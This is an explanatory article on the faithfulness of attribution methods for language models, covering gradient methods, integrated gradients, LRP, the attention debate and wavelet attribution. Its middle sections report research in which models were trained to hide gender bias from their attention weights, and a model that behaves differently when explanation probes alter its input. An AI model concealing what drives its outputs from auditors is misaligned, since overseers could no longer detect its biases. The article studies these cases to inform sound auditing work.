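# Faithful explanation of language models, and why wavelet and pixel attribution do not carry over to text

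## What is a faithful explanation of a language model's output?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, or a verdict about the text, such as whether a film review is favourable. The output depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell directly from them why the model produced a particular output. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computing that deals with human language) therefore use other methods to explain outputs. The most common kind of explanation gives each part of the input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. Many attribution methods were first developed for images, where the parts are pixels. Some later methods instead score wavelet coefficients, which measure how strongly a signal varies at one position and scale. Text consists of words, which can't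 be dimmed by ten per cent as pixels can, so language models need adapted or new methods. All of these methods raise the same worry that the scores may look sensible but misrepresent what the network did.

### From a sentence to a score

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a paper on explaining language models through groups of words, uses the line "Her acting never fails to impress" from a film review as its running example. When Kang and colleagues ask a language model whether the review is positive or negative, the model outputs "Positive".

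A program first splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model works with, and stores each one as an index into a fixed vocabulary. The index is only a label, so adjacent indices need not belong to related words. The model then replaces each index with an embedding, a list of numbers it learned for that token during training. Unlike indices, embeddings can be meaningfully added and averaged.

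Next, the network mixes the embeddings. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the mixing happens through self-attention. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, describe this as a function that takes a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and returns equally many new ones, each a weighted average of transformed versions of all the old ones:

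$$y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ij}\, f(x_i)$$

The numbers $a_{ij}$ are the attention weights. After one such layer the vector in the position of "fails" already carries something of "never" and of every other word, and later layers mix the mixtures. A classifier built on BERT, an early and much-studied transformer, passes the sentence through 12 of these blocks. It then takes the vector at one special position, which exists only for classification, and computes from it a raw score for each class, a logit. A last function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes,

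$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

where $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the two logits.

An attribution for this output is a list of six numbers, one for each word. A number is positive if the word moved the score towards "positive" and negative if it moved the score the other way. Readers usually see the list as a heat map, with stronger colour on the words with higher numbers. If the classifier added up a fixed amount for each word, those amounts would be the attribution, and there would be little reason to disagree about it.

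When Kang and colleagues replace "never" in the phrase "never fails to impress" with a neutral placeholder token, the model's classification changes from positive to negative. Methods that score one word at a time therefore credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the positive effect comes from the two words together. The same team's software, basics-lab's *Spectral Explainer* (2024), includes an example using this sentence that also scores interactions, the effects of a group of words beyond the sum of their separate effects. In that example, the pair "never" and "fails" scores 2.173, higher than the 1.436 for "impress" alone.

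Whether a list that puts a plus sign on "fails" is a good explanation depends on what one wants from it.

### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many researchers conflate the two or don't say which they mean.

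Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show the difference between a faithful explanation and a convincing one. A copy of all the model's weights is a perfectly faithful explanation because it leaves nothing out, but it convinces nobody because nobody can follow it. The second explanation comes from asking a person which words decided their own opinion of the review, then presenting the answer as the model's reasons. For the example sentence, the person would probably point to "never fails" and "impress", and readers would find that convincing even though the answer is not based on the model.

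An explanation that looks wrong may be unfaithful, or the model may really work in a way that people find odd. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a sentiment classifier whose explanation points to "the" and "a" rather than to words like "awesome". The explanation may be bad, or it may be correct because the classifier picked up an accidental pattern in its training data. A developer who discards such explanations because they look silly will discard some of the most useful ones.

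None of this is a formal definition. Both papers refer to the model's "reasoning process", but Lyu and colleagues admit that the phrase is loose and that researchers usually define faithfulness by whichever test they use. Some of those tests assume that two models with the same outputs must share a reasoning process. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, noting that different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list through different steps. An explanation can therefore reproduce a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model reached them.

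### A bias that the attention weights concealed

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. They write that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) deliberately built such a case in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. Attention weights are an appealing explanation because the network already computes them and they seem to show which parts of the input influence its output. The researchers asked whether a developer could hide a model's bias from these weights without removing the bias itself.

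Researchers trained networks to tell surgeons from other physicians by short biographies. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers increased the imbalance by keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. This made gendered words such as "she" and "Mr." a useful shortcut. One network was a bidirectional LSTM, an older design that processes a sentence word by word in both directions, with an attention layer on top. It classified 96.4% of the test cases correctly, compared with 93.3% for the same design without the gendered words. It placed 50.3% of its attention on those words.

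Then they changed the training. To the usual loss, the quantity that training drives down, they added a penalty

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - A)$$

where $A$ is the share of attention on the gendered words and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. It is zero when $A$ is zero and grows without limit as $A$ approaches 1. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the share fell to 0.08%. Accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

We can only infer from the accuracy that the network still used gender, and for the surgeons that inference rests on a margin of about three points. A companion task gives much stronger evidence. Its label was the person's gender, which the researchers had assigned from the pronouns alone. The LSTM scored 63.3% without pronouns and 100% with them, and it still scored 100% after training had reduced the attention on them to below a millionth of one per cent.

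The trick works because attention in such a network is applied to vectors that already contain information from neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, the LSTM still classified over 99% of cases correctly, since the information had moved to adjacent positions. The accuracy of a simpler network, which applied attention directly to the embeddings, dropped to about 50% under the same treatment. During training, its embeddings of the gendered words had grown so long that even a tiny attention weight on them affected the output.

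Three graduate students then looked at the surgeon predictions with the attention weights shown as highlighting, 50 examples for each version. With the original weights, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, they judged that it had influenced none, and they rated the highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, slightly below the original's 3.00. Three people is a very small panel, although they agreed almost perfectly, and the test does not measure how often attention misleads when nobody has tampered with it. But one working example is enough to rule out audits in which a regulator accepts attention weights from the company that trained the model.

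Other explanations can be abused in the same way. Lyu and colleagues describe a model by Slack and others that detects when part of its input has been deleted. The model relies on sensitive features such as race for ordinary inputs but ignores them for altered ones, so explanation methods that work by deletion do not detect its use of those features.

### Rules for testing faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed five rules for evaluating explanation methods, and Lyu and colleagues consider three of them the most important and the most ignored.

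One is to say what the evaluation measures, and above all not to report plausibility under the name of faithfulness.

Another is to evaluate faithfulness without using human judgements of an explanation's quality. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. The students, for example, gave the doctored highlighting 2.67 out of 4.

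The last of the three forbids using gold labels, the correct answers that human annotators supply, in evaluation, because a method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose a classifier called "Her acting never fails to impress" negative. A faithful explanation might put most of the weight on "fails". An evaluation that rewarded finding the words that justify "positive" would penalize this explanation even though it describes the model correctly.

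Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that designers' claims that a model is inherently interpretable must be checked like any other. They warn against treating better user performance as evidence of faithfulness. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the output more when content words are highlighted, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights don't explain how the model produced its output.

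These rules are mostly about what to avoid. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a heat map amounts to a claim about which words mattered, and that one can test the claim by erasing words. Two common measures do this: comprehensiveness (how far the model's score falls without the important tokens) and sufficiency (how far it falls with only those tokens left). Both measures rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it, and the phrase "never fails" is a clear counterexample.

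Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, which they call a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information, and the loss will show on some inputs. Critics can therefore nearly always find a counterexample, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that doing so has become unproductive. They would prefer to judge faithfulness by degree. A method may be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful enough only in some regions of the input space. They left others to develop such a scale.

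### The surveys and their families of methods

Most early work in the field explained outputs by scoring parts of the input. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) classifies 50 papers from the main NLP conferences of the preceding seven years. Of these, 46 explained single predictions ("local" explanations) and 4 explained a model's behaviour as a whole ("global" explanations). In 29 papers, the explanation was a set of importance scores for features, and all 29 displayed the scores with highlighting or something similar. Another 8 used a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original. The rest explained a prediction by similar examples, by the steps of its derivation, or by rules and programs.

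*Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) covers only explanations of single predictions. It discusses scoring input features, explanations that a model writes in ordinary language, and probing, which examines a model's internal states. It lists faithfulness as one of four qualities of an explanation, along with stability, comprehensibility and trustworthiness.

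*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers an even wider range of methods and groups them by the type of transformer they apply to. Encoder-only models such as BERT process a text in both directions at once, decoder-only models such as GPT-4 predict each token from the ones before it, and encoder-decoder models combine the two parts. Of the 24 methods in the paper's overview, only six attribute an output to input features. Several others prompt a model to write out its steps or justify its answer. Kang and colleagues consider these written reasons another output, with the same limitations as any other, and prefer scores based on the model's inputs and outputs.

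The survey by Lyu and colleagues is the one with faithfulness at its centre. It covers more than 110 methods in five families:

- Similarity-based methods look for training examples that the model represents in much the same way as the present input, so the explanation of the example sentence might be another review with the same turn of phrase.
- Analysis of model-internal structures examines single neurons or mechanisms such as attention.
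- Backpropagation-based methods start from the output score and work backwards through the network to the tokens, by gradients or by related rules.
- Counterfactual intervention changes or removes something, often a word, and records how the output moves.
- Self-explanatory models produce an explanation along with the prediction, sometimes as an extract from the input and sometimes as free text.

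The main ways to score input text are backpropagation and removing or replacing words. Attention weights also give a number for each token, but they have the defects described above. Some self-explanatory models score or select words too. Similarity-based methods do not score input words.

Lyu and colleagues do not say which family of methods is the most faithful. They argue that the methods within each family differ so much that a general verdict would be "impractical and unjust". Among the backpropagation methods they cover, for example, Guided Backpropagation produces tidy pictures even from an image network with random weights, while layer-wise relevance propagation did better than plain gradients when researchers deleted the words it had marked as relevant. Lyu and colleagues also did not run their own comparison, because the field has no accepted standard for judging faithfulness, and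 studies that each pick their own test often reach inconsistent results. They advise choosing method by method, and preferring methods that are designed to be faithful and have some supporting test results.

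## How do gradients assign importance to tokens?

Gradient methods explain a model's output by computing how a tiny change in each part of the input would change an output score. They use the same software that computes, during training, how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. For images, they compute the gradient for each pixel, or for each wavelet coefficient in wavelet versions. A token's index can't change by a tiny amount, so for text they compute the gradient for the token's embedding.

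### The plain gradient

Let $S$ be the score that needs explaining, such as the logit for "positive", and let $e_t$ be the embedding of token $t$, a list of $d$ numbers. The plain gradient for that token is

$$g_t = \left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial e_{t,1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_{t,d}}\right)$$

In "Her acting never fails to impress", each entry of the gradient for "never" is the rate at which the logit changes as one dimension of that token's embedding increases and everything else stays fixed.

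Researchers use different quantities for $S$. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses the difference between the scores of two possible next tokens, to explain why the model scored one above the other. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses the logit rather than the probability, partly because the softmax flattens out when a model is confident, which leaves almost no gradient.

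Flat regions also occur inside networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and 0 otherwise. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ is the only thing that could have raised the output from 0 to 1. This breaks a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity: if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.

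The plain gradient has another weakness, even where the output is not flat. In a linear model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient for feature $i$ is $w_i$, but the feature adds $w_i x_i$ to the output, so a feature with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its value is large. Lyu and colleagues describe this as the difference between responsiveness and contribution. In an image classifier, for example, the gradient shows which pixel changes would raise the score for "cat", not how much each pixel contributed to that score.

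### From a vector to one score

A heat map needs one number per token, and $g_t$ has $d$ of them. The usual ways to combine them are the length of the vector (its L2 norm), the sum or mean of its entries, and its dot product with the embedding:

$$\|g_t\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{t,k}^2}, \qquad \sum_k g_{t,k}, \qquad e_t \cdot g_t = \sum_k e_{t,k}\, g_{t,k}$$

*Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) compares versions of all three, and *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the mean with the L2 norm. An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows how much depends on the choice:

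| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm | Sum | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 3) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 1 | −2 |
| B | (2, 2) | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 1.5 | 3 |

Token A is twice as important as token B when measured by the norm. Token B scores higher when we use the sum, and both tokens support the output. Token B also scores higher when we use the dot product, but token A then counts against the output.

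The norm of a token's gradient is never negative, so a heat map of norms can't show whether "fails" moved the score towards "positive" or away from it. The sum of the gradient's components has a sign, but it is hard to interpret because it is the slope for adding the same amount to every embedding dimension at once, and nothing in language corresponds to that change. The dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding has a clearer meaning, as it is a linear estimate of how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero.

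### Gradient times input

The dot product is known as gradient times input. For a linear model without a constant term, its scores are exact because each feature gets $w_i x_i$ and the scores add up to the output. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models through their attributions, uses this method by default because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per example.

Multiplying the gradient by the input still fails in flat regions. In the example above, the score is $2 \times 0 = 0$. It also gives the wrong total when features interact. Suppose a model's output is $x_1 x_2$, where $x_1$ stands for "never" and $x_2$ for "fails", and each is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. With both words present, the output is 1. The gradient for each word is also 1, so each word gets a score of 1 and the total is 2, twice the model's output.

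The summed scores also differ greatly from the logit in real language models. Jantsch and colleagues measured this gap on 200 examples with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On their normalised scale, where 0 is an exact match, the gap was 1.01 for gradient times input and 6.59 for the plain gradient.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. Instead of one gradient at the input, the method averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. For one embedding dimension $i$, the score is

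$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the model's output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Adding the scores of a token's dimensions gives the token's score.

In the flat example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly the change in the output. This holds in general for networks that are differentiable almost everywhere:

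$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives the function's total change between the path's ends.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

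With one step and a zero baseline, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, and to add steps if they don't.

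Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided. For the product $x_1 x_2$, integrated gradients gives "never" and "fails" half a point each. The split is fair, but a reader can't tell from the two numbers that neither word would have had any effect alone. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not address interactions. They also discuss $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, where integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$. Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages over the orders in which features could be added, assign half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which result is preferable.

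In the paper's own test on text, the method revealed both sensible and accidental patterns in a network that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed. The network relied on "how many" to identify numerical questions, but it also used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

Most of the recent comparisons on large models favour integrated gradients over simpler gradient methods. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to steer language models and vision-language models. It found integrated gradients more reliable than the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Jantsch and colleagues blanked out tokens of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's input in order of importance. Their score, where higher is better, combines how well the top tokens alone preserved the model's answer with how far removing them destroyed it. On questions about a passage,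 integrated gradients scored 61.6 and gradient times input 29.2, while the plain gradient did worse than a random ranking. On film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, integrated gradients scored only 11.1.

### Choosing a baseline for text

Every integrated-gradients score is relative to a baseline input. For images, the baseline can be a black image, which is a valid input that contains no objects. Text has no obvious equivalent, so Sundararajan and colleagues use a vector of zeros for every token. They concede that this is not a valid text input, but justify it by observing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a zero vector would correspond to a word with no importance.

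"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that carries no signal and on which the model's output $F$ is near zero. For a two-class sentiment model, these aims can conflict because a neutral prediction has a probability of 0.5. Both can be met if $F$ is the difference between the two logits, which is zero when the model is undecided.

The common alternatives to a baseline of zeros are the embedding of the mask token, which replaces hidden words when models like BERT are trained, the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short texts, and the mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) compared the first two by giving a model inputs made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens. At a length of 50 tokens, the model's output was 0.08 for masks and 0.69 for padding, so they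 chose the mask.

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) chose a different baseline, zeros, in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. Their model, built on the BERT-like RoBERTa, rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They tried all four baselines on four collections of text. The differences were small, but the mask was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, even though it gave the smallest completeness error. A baseline with a low completeness error is therefore not necessarily the one that finds the words the model depends on. Similarly, using more than 50 steps barely changed the two faithfulness measures, while the completeness error kept falling until about 300 steps.

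These studies used different models and tasks, so neither refutes the other. In ordinary use nobody knows the correct explanation, so there is nothing to tune the baseline against. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to methods with settings like this. Models like GPT also have no mask token, which rules out Sinha Roy and Kundu's preferred option for most current chatbots.

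### Points that belong to no word

The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph, but the midpoint between the zero vector and the embedding of "impress" is a vector half as long, which almost certainly matches no word in the vocabulary. The network never received such a vector during training. All the words of the sentence are scaled together, so at the midpoint the model's input is six of these non-words. The gradients there have the same weight in the average as the gradient at the real sentence.

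In *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, Sanyal and Ren (2021) measured word-approximation error, the average distance from points on the integration path to their nearest word embeddings. For models trained on SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, integrated gradients had an error of 0.344 with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 0.669 with RoBERTa.

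Their remedy bends the path so that it passes close to real words. Completeness holds for any smooth path between baseline and input, not only a straight one, so a bent path still divides up the right total in principle. The score for dimension $i$ becomes

$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big)$$

where $x^1, x^2, \dots$ are the points on the way from the baseline to the input. To use this sum, Sanyal and Ren require each dimension to move in one direction only, never back. The algorithm builds the path backwards, from the word to the baseline, by repeating two operations:

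1. It looks among the current word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space and picks one as an anchor.
2. It adjusts the anchor. A dimension whose value lies between the current word's and the baseline's stays as it is. Any other dimension gets the current word's value, moved $1/m$ of the way towards the baseline.

The adjusted vector becomes a point on the path, and the search resumes from the anchor. Suppose a word has the embedding (4, 2), the baseline is (0, 0), $m$ is 4 and the anchor is (3, 5). The 3 stays because it lies between 0 and 4. The 5 is not between 0 and 2, so the algorithm replaces it with $2 - \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2 = 1.5$. The path then goes through (3, 1.5), which may be nearer to a word's embedding than an arbitrary point would be, but still does not match any word's embedding.

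Sanyal and Ren offer two rules for picking the anchor. The greedy rule takes the neighbour that the adjustment would move least, and the other takes the neighbour with the most dimensions already in range. They tested both on three models and three sets of film reviews, and report that the method beat integrated gradients in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT on SST2, the greedy rule raised comprehensiveness from 0.248 to 0.310 and lowered sufficiency, where lower is better, from 0.275 to 0.237. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, a set of longer reviews, where the path came closer to real words but the explanations got worse on all three measures.

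That exception and a control experiment both make it doubtful that distance from real words is the whole problem. In the control, Sanyal and Ren picked anchors at random from the entire vocabulary. They scored each method by log-odds, the logarithm of the predicted class's probability after masking the top 20% of words divided by its probability before. More negative scores are better. On IMDB with DistilBERT, integrated gradients scored −0.446, random anchors −0.834 and the better of the two proper rules −0.878. Most of the gain therefore came from passing near some words, regardless of which ones. Sanyal and Ren also note that they don't check whether the intermediate sentences make sense.

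### The uniform variant and its cost

Sinha Roy and Kundu object that a path built from neighbour to neighbour can wander far from both ends, with unevenly spaced points, and may even break the one-direction rule. Their version first marks equally spaced points on the straight line. It then searches for words around each mark, picks an anchor by one of Sanyal and Ren's two rules and adjusts it in the same way. It also replaces the padding baseline with the mask. They report these results for DistilBERT on SST2, with running times from a separate test at 30 steps each:

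| Method | Log-odds (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.950 | 0.248 | 0.275 | 1 |
| Discretized | −1.229 | 0.301 | 0.238 | 2 |
| Uniform discretized | −1.653 | 0.389 | 0.165 | 6 |

The improvement is large here and smaller elsewhere. On Rotten Tomatoes, another set of reviews, the uniform variant was no better than integrated gradients on sufficiency. The path and the baseline changed together, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed. The extra time matters less than it appears from the table. On Rotten Tomatoes, ten steps of the uniform variant took as long as 60 steps of integrated gradients and still gave better log-odds.

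The loss of completeness is greater. In Sanyal and Ren's test, the error of integrated gradients fell from 8.1% at 10 steps to 0.7% at 300, because more steps trace the same line more finely. The error of their own method rose from 2.3% to 11.0%, because each extra step adds another anchor and makes the path longer. Inserting midpoints between neighbouring points can reduce the error, but it reintroduces short straight lines. Sinha Roy and Kundu, who inserted midpoints, report median errors of 15% to 31% for their variant and 30% to 110% for Sanyal and Ren's method. For DistilBERT on SST2, they report an error of 33% for the older method, compared with about 4% in Sanyal and Ren's own test. A different neighbourhood size could account for some of this gap, since Sanyal and Ren's error varied from 21% with 10 neighbours to 5% with 500. When errors are this large, the scores no longer account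 for the output, and their ability to do so was a main reason for using integrated gradients.

Another method, sequential integrated gradients, moves one word at a time from the mask to its embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. Aghababaei and colleagues found that it took ten times as long as ordinary integrated gradients and improved only comprehensiveness, and only on texts of up to about ten tokens. They did not test the discretized method, citing its computational demands and its lack of consistent gains on RoBERTa.

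### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) redistributes the output score instead of averaging gradients. It treats the score as a quantity called relevance and passes it back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the embeddings. The total relevance should be the same in every layer, a rule called conservation. Bach and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers.

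For a linear layer that computes $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, the rule that Arras and colleagues use is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in the upper layer and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 8, they receive 6 and 2. A token's score is the sum of the relevance that arrives at its embedding, and it can be negative.

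Transformers need additional rules because self-attention multiplies the attention weights by the vectors they average, and both depend on the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early adaptation of LRP to the transformer, but it used LRP to rank parts of the network and did not trace relevance back to the words. In 2022 Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights as constants, so that all the relevance goes to the averaged vectors. This explains what information the model passed on, but not why it attended to one word rather than another. If "never" affected the output mainly by redirecting attention to "fails", this rule would miss that effect.

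AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. Half then flows into the attention weights and back through the softmax that produced them, where the rule is equivalent to gradient times input. As Arras and colleagues explain, this step breaks strict conservation because a softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. Some of the relevance therefore belongs to no input, much like the relevance that a layer's constant term $b_j$ absorbs. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) contrasts the two treatments of attention, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) names a further gap in its title, the attribution of relevance to token positions. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP to models that process images along with text.

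Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP because it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, and they think an attribution shouldn't depend on implementation details. Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation of how a network reached its output might rightly differ between two networks that got there by different steps. The more serious problem is that someone has to choose the rules. For example, splitting a product's relevance equally between its factors is simple, but nothing about the network dictates it. Arras and colleagues report that when Ali's team tested LRP and Achtibat's team tested AttnLRP, each team found its own method best.

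### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights take no extra computation to obtain, but objections to them predate the transformer's dominance. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that in an LSTM with attention, a word can also influence the output through the network's memory, and the weights do not reflect that influence. Lyu and colleagues trace the later argument.

In "Attention is Not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace searched trained classifiers for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the real weights were highest on "waste" and "asking". When the researchers shifted them to "myself" and "was", the prediction stayed the same. If the weights can change this much with so little effect on the output, it is hard to regard them as its cause.

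Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with "Attention is Not Not Explanation". Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights by hand instead of training a model to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter tried to train models to produce such weights, but seldom succeeded. Pruthi and colleagues then weakened this defence by training their surgeon classifier to produce misleading attention without losing accuracy.

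Other defenders of attention argued that the critics had studied the wrong tasks. In machine translation, changing the attention weights that link the output sentence to the input sentence substantially alters the translation. Bastings and Filippova concluded in 2020 that people who want a faithful explanation of which input words mattered should use gradients or word removal, and that attention remains worth studying for other reasons.

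Some researchers tried to improve attention-based explanations by combining attention weights across all layers, a technique called attention rollout. *GlobEnc* (2022) applied rollout to attribution maps that also included other parts of each layer, and found that the combined maps matched gradient scores better than single-layer maps did. This shows only that two explanation methods agree, and Lyu and colleagues doubt that gradients are reliable enough to serve as the standard.

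Jantsch and colleagues compared attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average attention from the last token beat integrated gradients on all three datasets, by 72.4 to 61.6 on questions about a passage and by a negligible 11.5 to 11.1 on film reviews. Rollout did worse than average attention on every dataset, scoring 28.9 on the passage questions. The researchers were promoting a rival method, which came first on all three datasets, and they tested each method by replacing tokens with zero vectors, an unusual input for the model. Still, the result suggests that attention weights can be a good way to find the passage a model drew its answer from. Because the weights are never negative, they can't show whether a word counted for or against that answer.

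## How does wavelet attribution explain image and sound classifiers?

With images, gradient methods avoid the problem of points that belong to no word. However, their usual output, a heatmap over pixels, shows which region affected the classification but not what in that region mattered. When a heatmap for the class "fox" is bright over the ear, the network may have used the fur's texture, the ear's outline or both, since they occupy the same pixels.

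*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to which units receive attribution scores. Pixels are an odd choice, especially for sound, where most methods draw the heatmap on a spectrogram, a picture of a recording's frequencies over time. Kasmi and colleagues propose scoring wavelet coefficients instead, which separate fine detail from coarse structure and still have a position in the image or recording.

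### A wavelet transform on four pixels

The simplest wavelet transform, named after the mathematician Alfréd Haar, processes values in pairs. Take a row of four pixels with the brightness values 10, 12, 200 and 202, so two dark pixels and then two bright ones. For each pair $(x_1, x_2)$ the transform computes half the sum and half the difference:

$$a = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2}$$

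The half-sums are 11 and 201, and the half-differences are −1 and −1. Together they determine the original row, because $x_1 = a + d$ and $x_2 = a - d$. If we set both differences to zero and invert the transform, we get 11, 11, 201, 201. The row is slightly blurred, but the jump from dark to bright is still there.

Repeating the step on the two half-sums gives a half-sum of 106 and a half-difference of −95. The row is now four coefficients: 106 for the overall brightness, −95 for the large edge in the middle, and a −1 for the fine detail on each side. Setting only the −95 to zero and rebuilding the row gives 105, 107, 105, 107, which removes the edge but keeps the fine detail.

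Other wavelets replace the half-difference with a smoother comparison of neighbouring values. In general, a wavelet is a short wiggle $\psi$ with an average of zero, and each coefficient measures how well a shifted and rescaled copy of it matches the signal $g$:

$$\langle g, \psi_{j,k} \rangle = \int g(x)\, \psi_{j,k}(x)\, dx, \qquad \psi_{j,k}(x) = 2^{j/2}\, \psi(2^j x - k)$$

Here $j$ sets the scale and $k$ the position. The Haar wavelet is 1 on the first half of an interval and −1 on the second, so the integral is the half-difference up to a constant factor. Images need separate coefficients for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail at each scale. The method's project page, *Feature attribution in the Wavelet domain*, recommends Haar wavelets for sharp jumps and smoother wavelets, such as Daubechies, for gradual transitions. The choice of wavelet therefore affects what an explanation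 can show.

### The Wavelet Attribution Method

The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) of Kasmi and colleagues computes a gradient for each coefficient as follows:

1. It transforms the input $x$ into coefficients $z = \mathcal{W}(x)$.
2. It inverts the transform and passes the result, which is the original input again, to the classifier.
3. It differentiates the score $f_c$ of the chosen class with respect to $z$, through both the classifier and the inverse transform.

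The basic map takes the absolute value of this gradient:

$$\gamma(z) = \left| \frac{\partial f_c(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(z))}{\partial z} \right|$$

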